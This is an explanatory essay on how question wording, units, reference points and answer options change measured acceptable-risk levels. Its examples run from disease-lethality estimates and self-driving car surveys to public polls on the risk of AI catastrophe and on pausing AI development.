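Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people how deadly 20 illnesses and other hazards were, using four versions of the question that should all lead to the same death rate. One group estimated how many people die for every 100,000 who have a disease. Another was told how many people had it and estimated how many of them died. A third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, and a fourth was told the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors. The researchers converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected.

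| What people estimated | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 affected | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
| Number of deaths | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| Number of survivors | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| *Rate in public health statistics* | *6* | *800* | *16,250* |

For diabetes, the highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. An analyst who saw only the fourth group's answers would report that the public greatly exaggerates the danger of diabetes, while one who saw only the third group's would report dangerous complacency. The third group did worst. Its average answer for heart attacks was equivalent to more than 700 survivors for each death, when the actual figure was about five. Fischhoff and MacGregor could not explain the whole pattern with any one cause. Reluctance to write very large numbers would explain why the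 fourth group's estimates of survivors were too low, but not why the third group's numbers were far too high. A second experiment with different people produced much the same differences.

People mostly agreed on which conditions were deadlier, whichever question they answered. The four rankings correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.83, and all four were close to the official ranking. The participants evidently already knew something about the relative danger of influenza and heart attacks. But they had no firm idea of the absolute rates, and an acceptable-risk level is an absolute rate.

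The largest shift of this kind concerns human extinction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also asked college graduates some of the same questions. These graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the tournament's report, gives the 912 graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 as 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2%, 0.38% and 3%, in the same order.

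In a follow-up survey, the institute gave respondents from the same sample some examples of low-probability events and asked them for odds instead of a percentage. Their median for extinction by 2100 was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5% and amounts to less than one in a billion a year over 75 years. The graduates had appeared almost as worried as the experts under the first procedure, but under the second they were far less worried than the superforecasters, whose median was 150,000 times higher. In a reply under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee writing in a personal capacity recalled that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and thought the tournament's own forecasters were less likely to have been affected.

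The second survey introduced both the odds format and the examples, so these results can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Either could have had a large effect. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, and a person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may settle for that or something a little higher. To report odds of 1 in 15 million, she would have to enter 0.0000067%. With odds, she can just write a bigger number. The examples also act as anchors, because someone who has just read about several very rare events has tiny probabilities in mind and may choose a similar or smaller one for an event she considers rarer still. The respondents had also answered once before and may have thought more about the subject since. To separate these causes, researchers would need four randomly chosen groups of new respondents, two answering in percentages and two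 in odds, with only one group in each pair seeing the examples.

These are risk estimates, but they matter for acceptable-risk levels because advocates compare the two. Someone who says in a percentage survey that the risk of extinction is 5% and that she would accept 1% seems to want AI development slowed or stopped. If an analyst instead compares that 1% limit with her estimate from the odds survey, the estimate is 150,000 times smaller than the limit, and she seems to have no objection. Asking for both numbers in the same format would avoid this mismatch, but it would help only partly if changing the format moved her estimate and her limit by different amounts.

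### How much risk patients accept in return for a cure

Medical researchers have a direct way to measure acceptable-risk levels. They describe a treatment's benefit and danger to a person, then vary the danger until she would refuse the treatment. The highest risk she would still take is her maximum acceptable risk. In a version called the standard gamble, she chooses between living with a health problem for the rest of her life and having a treatment that either cures it completely or kills her. Health economists use the answers to value states of health. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and a person is indifferent between her condition and a treatment with a probability *p* of death, then her condition is worth 1 − *p*.

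Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006), in *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon*, used the standard gamble to test whether people accept less risk when the same probability is written with larger numbers. They interviewed 200 Spanish economics students about four health states. Half saw the risk as deaths out of 100 patients, and the other half saw it as deaths out of 1,000.

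| State of health to be cured | Median accepted risk of death, shown per 100 | Median accepted risk of death, shown per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems with walking and washing | 15% | 5.5% |
| Moderate pain and anxiety, some trouble with work and leisure | 20% | 9.2% |
| All of these together | 40% | 30% |
| The same, and unable to wash or dress | 62.5% | 50% |

The students accepted a much lower risk of death when they saw it per 1,000, and for the mildest condition their limit was almost two-thirds lower. The groups had given the four conditions similar ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, so it is unlikely that one group just disliked illness more. Pinto-Prades and colleagues had also tried to prevent the effect. They gave everyone a practice question a week beforehand, always stated the number of patients cured as well as the number killed, and illustrated both with rows of human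 figures. Similar pictures eliminated the 1-in-X effect in one of Pighin's experiments, but they did not remove the difference here.

The median fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points for every condition, which is a small change relative to a limit of 62.5% but a very large one relative to a limit of 15%. A limit that starts below 10% cannot fall by 10 points, and four conditions are too few to show what happens to limits of 0.1% or one in a million. Still, the pattern gives no reason to expect that very low limits are less affected.

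In a second experiment, the same researchers visited 360 members of the Spanish public at home. Participants imagined that they had been hurt in a road accident and compared two treatments. The first nearly always led to recovery within three or four months but had a 1% risk of a worse outcome, with two weeks in hospital and 18 months of gradual recovery. The second could restore them to normal health within days, and they stated the highest risk of the worse outcome they would accept for it. Those who saw the risks per 100 accepted 37% on average, and those who saw them per 1,000 accepted 17.6%. The medians were further apart, at 33.5% and 9.5%. The two groups gave almost identical answers to a separate question about a risk of death, which both saw per 1,000.

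Denominator neglect would explain the second result, because 335 cases of serious injury in 1,000 sound worse than 33.5 in 100, although the rate is the same. The 1-in-X effect may have contributed as well. One group saw the first treatment's risk as "1 in 100" and the other as "10 in 1,000". If "1 in 100" looks larger, the first group would have found that treatment less attractive and accepted more risk to avoid it. People may also have thought in multiples of the number they were shown. The first group's median answer was 33.5 times its starting figure of 1 case, and the second group's was 9.5 times its starting figure of 10.

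The starting point can also affect how much risk a patient seems to accept. An interviewer who starts with a very low risk and gradually raises it will stop at the first level that makes the patient hesitate, while one who starts high and comes down will stop at the first level she can tolerate. If she is unsure about everything between 2% and 10%, the first interviewer may record 2% and the second 10%. Ariely and colleagues think an arbitrary number can decide the answer within this kind of uncertain range. Pinto-Prades and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by alternating between the ends of the scale. They asked about a 5% risk of death, then 90%, then 10%, then 80%, and so on until they had narrowed the answer down to an interval, and the student then wrote an exact figure within it. Both groups went through the same sequence, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it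 may have raised or lowered both sets of answers.

The range of levels on offer matters too. None of the risks in that sequence was below 5%. A student who would accept no more than 1 in 10,000 could refuse every treatment and write in a lower number, but only after reading a series of risks at least 500 times too high for her. If she answered per 100 patients, she also had to write 0.01 deaths. For the mildest condition, the median accepted risk in one group was 5.5%, close to the bottom of the range, and a sequence that began at 0.1% might have produced a lower figure.

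Earlier questions can also set a standard for later ones. A patient who has just considered a crippling illness may think a mild one hardly worth any risk, while someone who sees the mild one first has nothing to compare it with. Pinto-Prades and colleagues shuffled the four conditions by computer for each student, so these effects should largely have balanced out in the averages. They would still affect each student's answers, which is a problem for a doctor who wants to know what a particular patient would accept.

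### When a tenfold difference hardly matters to people

Economists have found another sign that people attach little meaning to small probabilities. If a person wants to reduce her risk of dying and the reduction is small, she should be willing to pay about twice as much for a reduction that is twice as large. The reasoning is short. Let *u*(*w*) be the value of being alive with wealth *w*, let death have a value of 0, and let *p* be her present risk. The most she should pay for a reduction of Δ is the amount *x* at which she is no better or worse off:

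(1 − *p* + Δ) × *u*(*w* − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*)

When Δ and *x* are small, this gives

*x* ≈ Δ × *u*(*w*) / [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)]

where *u*′(*w*) is the value of a little more money. Nothing in the fraction depends on Δ, so the payment should rise in proportion to it. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys that asked for such payments in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), and concluded that the amounts people state are not nearly sensitive enough to the size of the reduction. If someone offers $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and $120 to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000, an analyst who divides the payment by the risk will find that she values her life at $1 million in the first case and $240,000 in the second.

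Her two answers make more sense if she is paying for "some extra safety" and treating the probability as a detail. Fischhoff and MacGregor's participants were also not sensitive enough to size when they estimated death rates. They tended to overestimate the lowest rates and underestimate the highest. Even in the most accurate group, a condition ten times as deadly as another received an estimate only about six times as high.

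This kind of insensitivity makes every other effect of wording on acceptable-risk levels more serious. Imagine a survey in which the share of people who would accept a risk of catastrophe in return for some benefit rises by only 10 points each time the risk falls by a factor of ten: 30% would accept a 1% risk, 40% would accept 0.1%, 50% would accept 0.01% and 60% would accept 0.001%. An analyst would report that the typical respondent accepts 0.01%. Now suppose that a different wording raises acceptance by 10 points at every level, less than half the difference that Slovic and colleagues found in support for a seat-belt law. Half of the respondents now accept 0.1%, so the reported limit is ten times higher. If acceptance had instead risen by 40 points with each tenfold fall in risk, the same change of wording would have less than doubled the limit. An analyst can tell these cases apart only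 if the survey asks about several levels of risk.

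## How much do comparisons and reference points move the number?

Units and answer scales change how large a risk looks, but people's answers also depend on what they compare the risk with. A reference point is the state or standard a person uses to judge whether an outcome is better or worse. Someone who thinks the world is safe today will see a 1% chance of catastrophe as a new danger, while someone who believes the chance is already 5% may see 1% as a great improvement.

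### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak of disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes for fighting it:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

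Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die, while the gamble carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of the students who read about lives saved and only 22% of those who read about deaths. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

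They explain it by the reference point that each wording suggests. "Saved" invites people to start from a world in which all 600 die, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" invites them to start from a world in which everyone lives, so every death is a loss. In both directions, each additional life makes less difference to people than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving *n* lives has a value of √*n* and losing *n* lives has a value of −√*n*. The students would then compare:

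- Lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1 for the certain programme, and ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 for the gamble.
- Deaths: −√400 = −20 for the certain programme, and ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 for the gamble.

The certain programme comes out ahead when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble comes out ahead when they are described as deaths, although the people and the probabilities are the same. In the theory, people also feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. That does not affect the choice here, because each version contains only gains or only losses, but it would matter to someone weighing a new danger against a new benefit.

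Later researchers have confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, as part of the Many Labs project. The groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations (roughly equivalent to a gap of nearly 30 percentage points), compared with about 1.1 (50 points) in the original. Anton Kühberger found a small to moderate effect overall in his 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risky choice, which also covers many other problems.

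A 30-point gap between programmes may not occur for acceptable-risk levels. If it did, it would change the reported limit 1,000-fold in a survey where acceptance rises by only 10 points with each tenfold fall in risk.

People seem to treat zero risk as a special reference point. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people give small probabilities too much weight, so a measure that cuts a risk from 1% to nothing will appeal to them more than one that cuts it from 2% to 1%. They cite an unpublished experiment on a vaccine that lowered the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told it worked in half of cases than when told it fully protected against one of two equally likely strains. A survey about AI could produce a similar difference by describing a safety rule as closing off one route to catastrophe rather than lowering the total risk.

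People can also judge a risk from a reference point other than the present. A gambler who has lost $140 at the races can judge a last $10 bet on a long shot from where she stands now, as a small stake for a large prize, or from where she began the day, as a chance to break even. Tversky and Kahneman expect her to take more risk in the second case, and they point out that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. Similarly, a person who thinks her society is already heading for disaster might accept a gamble that she would refuse if she felt safe.

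### Inferring acceptable risk from accident records

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure acceptable risk without asking people what they would accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial and error. If so, accident records should show how much risk people accept in return for a given benefit. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, Starr compared deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit per person, and his best-known result became central to later risk criteria.

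Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list three things that Starr thought the records indicated:

- The public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- People seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.
- The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit justifies eight times the risk.

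Starr attached caveats to all of this, and Otway and Cohen complain mainly that other people cited his numbers as if they were laws of behaviour. When they reexamined his data, they found very little support for the factor of 1,000. His curve for involuntary risks had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Since natural hazards have no benefit, he placed that point arbitrarily. Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three and found that risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities.

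On those curves, the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks shrinks about 18-fold each time the benefit doubles, until the curves cross and the ratio is 1. Otway and Cohen did not propose a sixth-power law, and three points support one no better than they support a cube law. But if such different curves fit the same data, the data do not establish a single ratio.

The benefit estimates were as uncertain as the curves. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen divided the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries by the population and got about $100. Under Starr's cube law, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the difference he claimed between voluntary and involuntary risks. The cube law itself came partly from miners' wages,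 which were higher where the work was more dangerous. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, to leave only the extra pay for danger, the relationship between pay and risk became close to a straight line.

Starr's method takes the present level of risk as its reference point. It assumes that whatever risk society puts up with is acceptable, so a new technology passes if it is no more dangerous than existing ones with similar benefits. A miner who can find no other job therefore counts as having accepted the danger of the mine. Accident records also leave out what people believed about a risk when they took it. Starr noticed that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer, and he thought the level at which the risk settled probably reflected society's true judgment. Otway and Cohen replied that while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, real disposable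 income grew about fourfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could now afford a car.

### Asking how much safer an activity should be

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly whether the risks they lived with were acceptable. Their participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the method in *What makes risk acceptable?* and report a close replication from 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online.

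Both studies covered the same 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated how risky each one was for society, giving the least risky a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. The rest rated benefits the same way. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined risk as acceptable when extra safety would not be worth the cost of restricting or changing the activity. Participants who thought an activity was too risky filled in how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it could be riskier filled in how many times riskier.

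The researchers converted these answers into an adjustment factor. It was 1 for "acceptable", 5 for "five times safer" and one-fifth for "five times riskier". They averaged the factors across participants and calculated:

acceptable level = perceived risk / adjustment factor

Here are some of the results from 2013, using the answers of participants who had rated risks:

| Activity | Perceived risk | Adjustment factor | Acceptable level |
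|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Railways | 35 | 0.9 | 37.8 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 46.4 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 1.6 | 12.2 |

Read literally, the table implies that Americans would accept more than ten times as much risk from handguns as from cars, although they had rated cars as more than twice as beneficial. The answers make more sense if the participants were judging a change from the present. A person may think handguns very dangerous but call the present level of risk acceptable because she doubts that stricter laws would do more good than harm. We therefore learn little from her answer about how much danger she thinks handguns are worth in themselves.

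The questionnaire may have strengthened participants' tendency to choose the present level. A participant who answered "presently acceptable" could move straight on, while the other two answers required a number. Participants made 30 of these judgments in a study that took about 90 minutes and paid $3, and Fox-Glassman and Weber already knew from a pilot that people found the task taxing. About 66% of the judgments were "presently acceptable", 26% were "too risky" and 8% were "could be riskier".

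In 1978, though, only 40% of judgments favoured the present level and 50% called for more safety, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the League's members may have had stricter standards, but they think it more likely that answers changed because many of the risks had fallen. US firearm deaths, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. People may have kept a fixed standard that the lower risks now met, or their standard may have moved with the present level. In the second case, a person who called the present level of firearm risk acceptable in both years had lowered her limit by about a third without changing her answer. Two surveys that both use the present level as their reference point cannot distinguish these explanations.

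The 1978 study found that people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, with correlations of 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. In 2013 both correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants ranked the activities by risk in much the same order in both years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. But the highest average risk rating fell from 250 in 1978 to 77 in 2013, although participants in both years used the same open-ended scale. People again agreed much better on the order of the risks than on their size, and the formula for the acceptable level depends on size.

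The 2013 participants also disagreed with Starr about which risks are voluntary. On a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), they rated motor vehicles about 3.0 and commercial aviation 2.9. Starr had counted both as involuntary, and they made up half of the points on his curve for involuntary risks.

### How much safer than a human driver?

The obvious standard of comparison for self-driving cars is the human driver. Some US lawmakers and regulators have considered allowing the cars on the road once they are as safe as human drivers, or twice as safe. Starr's method would support the more lenient rule, since a self-driving car that offers at least the benefits of an ordinary one should be acceptable at the same level of risk. Surveys suggest the public would disagree.

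In a Chinese survey that Liu, Yang and Xu published in 2019, each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving cars, not both. Participants rated a series of yearly death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and analysed the responses from both countries together, with 1,048 participants in all.

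Acceptance fell steadily as the death rate rose on a logarithmic scale. If *f* is the death rate and *A* the percentage of people who accept it, the relationship is roughly

*A* = *a* − *b* log₁₀(*f*)

and solving it for *A* = 50 gives the death rate that half of the participants would accept. Suppose acceptance of self-driving cars is *d* points lower at every death rate. Their acceptable risk is then lower by a factor of 10^(*d*/*b*). If acceptance fell by 20 points for each tenfold rise in risk, for example, a gap of 13 points between the two kinds of car would be enough to make people seem to want self-driving cars 4.5 times as safe.

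| Yearly risk of death on the road | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept, human-driven cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 476,000 |
| Half accept, self-driving cars | 1 in 455,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual traffic | 1 in 11,800 | 1 in 5,300 |

In both countries, participants accepted between a fifth and a quarter as much risk from self-driving cars as from human-driven ones. But they also wanted human-driven cars to be much safer than they are. Compared with actual traffic, a self-driving car would have to be 38 times as safe to satisfy half of the Koreans and 376 times as safe to satisfy half of the Chinese. Peng Liu described the first ratio in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, saying that participants implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as "the current human-driven vehicles". A regulator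 who took this to mean current traffic would set a risk limit about 80 times too high for the typical Chinese participant.

The ratio between the risks accepted from the two kinds of car seems more stable than the absolute levels. It was similar in both countries, even though the Chinese participants accepted only a fifth as much risk from human drivers as the Koreans did and lived with more than twice the death rate. The absolute levels also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. A person who finds 1 death in 10,000 "hard to accept" may still accept it, as she arguably does whenever she gets into a car, and counting her as accepting it would raise both limits. Her choice of label should affect the ratio less, provided that both groups used the labels in the same way.

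Liu and colleagues then tried direct comparisons with the average driver. Chinese and Korean students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car that was as safe as the average human driver. In both countries, students rated the risk of the self-driving ride as less acceptable, by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, which the researchers attributed to lower trust in the machine. When 120 other Koreans read that the car was five times as safe as the average driver, they accepted its risk as readily as earlier participants had accepted the human driver's. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. But they tested only equal and fivefold safety, and the original gap in acceptability was small, so a car two or three times as safe might also have removed it.

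The average driver is a low standard for anyone who believes she drives better than average. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2021, from three studies with 4,566 participants, that this belief helps to explain why consumers demand such extreme safety from self-driving cars. If a driver thinks her crash risk is half the average, she will see a car twice as safe as the average driver as only equal to her, and a car four times as safe as the average driver as twice as safe as she is. If a survey asked her to compare the car with herself instead of the average driver, she could give half the number and mean the same level of risk.

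Other kinds of transport would provide different starting points. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants were roughly content with the safety of railways and would have accepted slightly more risk from commercial aviation, but they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times as safe. So a survey that compares self-driving taxis with trains starts from a level of risk that people accept, while one that compares them with cars starts from a level that many already reject. Much the same would apply to AI, for which some people have proposed aviation as a benchmark.

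The choice of standard also affects how many people die. A car four to five times as safe as a human driver would cause 75% to 80% fewer deaths per mile. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They estimated that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, and in some scenarios more than half a million over 30. Liu and colleagues doubt that the public would put up with the crashes early self-driving cars would cause, and fear a backlash could delay the technology. They therefore describe levels of risk instead of a single limit. A self-driving car no safer than human drivers would be "unacceptable", one four to five times as safe might be "tolerable", and only one dozens to hundreds of times safer than current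 traffic would be "broadly acceptable".

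## What have surveys found about the AI catastrophe risk people will accept?

Few surveys ask people directly what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. One that does is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which 933 Australians took part in 2025. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025. Noetel, one of the researchers, gives three results that bear on acceptable risk:

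- 94% expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.
- 80% would back a ten-year wait for advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for an end to climate change and 20 more years of life.

Noetel paraphrases SARA's questions, and small differences from the original wording could matter. A respondent might take "catastrophic" to mean the end of humanity, a disaster that kills a tenth of it, or an economic collapse that kills hardly anyone. Unless the questionnaire defined the word, people who accepted or refused the same 1% risk may have had very different harms in mind.

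Each question also gave respondents a different comparison. The first used an existing industry, the second a 5% risk that a delay would reduce, and the third a world without the risk or the benefits. Only the third comes close to measuring an acceptable-risk level. If half of respondents refused a 1% risk and the other half would take it, the typical limit is about 1%. Support for the delay doesn't show what limit people would accept, because a person can welcome a drop in risk from 5% to 0.5% and still think 0.5% is far too high.

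### How cautious were the answers?

On paper, the bargain in the third question was very generous. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and could have 60 instead, but with a probability *p* that everyone dies at once. If she cares only about the length of her own life, she breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 60 = 40

which gives *p* = 1/3. She should take the bargain at any risk below 33%, and half of the Australians refused it at 1%.

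They could have had good reasons. A parent may care more about her children's survival than about 20 more years for herself, and some people object to risking other people's lives without their consent. Others may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. But some respondents may have reacted to the word "catastrophic" and paid little attention to the percentage, in which case they would have refused a 0.1% risk too. Noetel gives the result for only one level of risk, so we can't tell how many people had a limit just under 1% and how many would have refused any risk.

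The question about delays did at least vary how much people would have to give up for safety. Noetel says that even a 50-year delay had majority support. Assuming it offered the same reduction in risk as a 10-year delay, support fell by less than 30 points between the two. For a 60-year-old, 10 years is a long wait, but 50 years means never seeing the benefits of advanced AI. Such a small drop could mean that people were endorsing caution in general and giving little weight to the number of years, just as people who pay for a safety measure often give little weight to how much it reduces the risk. However, someone who expects little benefit from AI loses little by waiting and can sensibly support a delay of any length. Many respondents may have felt this way, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

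### What "as safe as aviation" means as a number

To compare the first answer with the third, we have to turn the safety of commercial aviation into a probability of catastrophe. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Spread over 8 billion people, 150 deaths a year is an annual risk of 1 in 53 million for each person. Over 75 years it comes to

75 × 150 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 711,000

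or 0.00014%. A 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is about 7,000 times as high. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it is 0.1%, which is about 700 times as high.

The same survey therefore seems to produce two acceptable-risk levels, one around 1% and one thousands of times lower. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample, or about 410 people, expected AI to be as safe as aviation and did not refuse the 1% risk, since 94% and 50% add up to 144%. Noetel does not say whether all 933 people answered both questions, and some of those who did not refuse may have been unsure. If separate groups answered SARA's two questions, the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but they would still give a regulator two very different limits.

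The size of the discrepancy depends on what "as safe as aviation" means. An average over everyone alive includes billions of people who rarely or never fly. Someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash. The US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic aircraft failures gives a much looser standard. An AI system could meet that limit for every hour of 75 years of continuous operation, or about 657,000 hours, and still have a 1 in 1,520 chance of causing a catastrophe.

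| What "as safe as aviation" could mean | Limit | How many times higher a 1% risk of extinction is |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as one flight | 1 in 30 million | 300,000 |
| The average person's share of air deaths over 75 years | 1 in 711,000 | 7,100 |
| The risk to someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, for 75 years | 1 in 1,520 | 15 |

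Respondents probably had none of these numbers in mind. People know that planes rarely crash and that the authorities inspect them, license pilots and investigate accidents. Someone who wants AI to meet aviation's standards may be asking for the same kind of supervision, and Noetel also argues that AI needs its own regulation, as aviation does. About nine in ten respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. If respondents meant supervision, a person could consistently ask for aviation's standards and accept a 1% risk for an enormous benefit, because she would be naming the precautions she expects in one answer and the risk she would tolerate in the other.

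The aviation question, as Noetel describes it, also mentioned no benefit. People can easily ask for a very high standard of safety when they don't have to give anything up for it, and few would tell an interviewer that AI should be less safe than a plane. The third question offered the end of climate change and two extra decades of life. People who would accept no measurable risk from a chatbot might accept a 1% risk for those benefits.

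### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel's headline claim is that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect it to be. He adds that AI experts would put the figure at 30,000. He does not show his calculation, but a fairly simple one reproduces both numbers.

His range for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, from 2% to 12%, matches the estimates of superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The same superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, which leaves 1.62% for lesser catastrophes. If each of these kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the expected number of deaths is

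(0.38% × 8 billion) + (1.62% × 0.8 billion) ≈ 43 million

Over 75 years, that is about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the 150 from aviation. The experts' estimates were 3% for extinction and 12% for any catastrophe, and the same steps give about 28,000 times. Both results round to Noetel's figures. They also fit his picture of five Dreamliners crashing every day, since 4,000 times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, or about 330 for each plane. He may have reached the numbers by another route, but any similar calculation has to make assumptions like these:

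- Catastrophes that stop short of extinction kill only a tenth of humanity. If they killed half, the multiple for the superforecasters would rise from about 3,900 to 8,500.
- Every expected death counts the same. The calculation treats 11,250 deaths in plane crashes over 75 years as equal to a 1 in 711,000 chance that everyone dies. Many people would think extinction worse, because it would also prevent future generations from existing.
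- The standard that Australians expect is aviation's death rate per head of world population. The other readings of "as safe as aviation" change the result by large factors.
- The forecasters are roughly right. In the institute's follow-up survey, where members of the public answered in odds, the median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, about 20 times *below* the aviation level.

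The only survey answer used in this calculation is the 94%, which provides the comparison with aviation. Everything else comes from accident statistics and forecasts. An analyst who instead took the 1% risk that half of the respondents refused as the public's limit would compare it with the superforecasters' 2% and report that AI was about twice as risky as people would accept. The choice between the two survey questions thus changes the headline from "twice" to "4,000 times", and nothing in the survey shows which of them better reflects what Australians value.

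### Pausing, slowing or stopping

Most other polls ask what should happen to AI development without mentioning probabilities. In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development, at least four polls asked Americans a version of this question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one that Public First ran for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the third. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the fourth, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, also gives the results for that poll's less cautious options.

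| Poll | Respondents | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough", so pause to reduce risks; continue, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Several, including slowing down and stopping | Most wanted to slow down and very few to stop completely |
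| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September | 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be a good thing; a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; slow down; keep the current pace; go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |

Depending on the poll, almost half of Americans want to halt AI development, or under a third, or hardly any. Much of this variation may come from the answer options. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop *until* someone had evaluated the safety of powerful systems, which is a milder step than stopping for good. Politico's respondents had no option to slow down, and each of their two choices came with a reason. Since people look for reasons when they choose, some may have picked an answer because of the phrase "good enough", even if they had never thought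 of AI that way.

The Politico and Quinnipiac results could have come from a public with the same opinions, without anyone changing their mind or forming a new preference between the two polls. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who would stop could all have chosen Politico's pause, and the 19% who would keep going or speed up could have chosen to continue. The 47% who wanted to slow down would have found no matching option. If 18 of those 47 points had gone to the pause, 12 to continuing and 17 to neither, the totals would have matched Politico's results.

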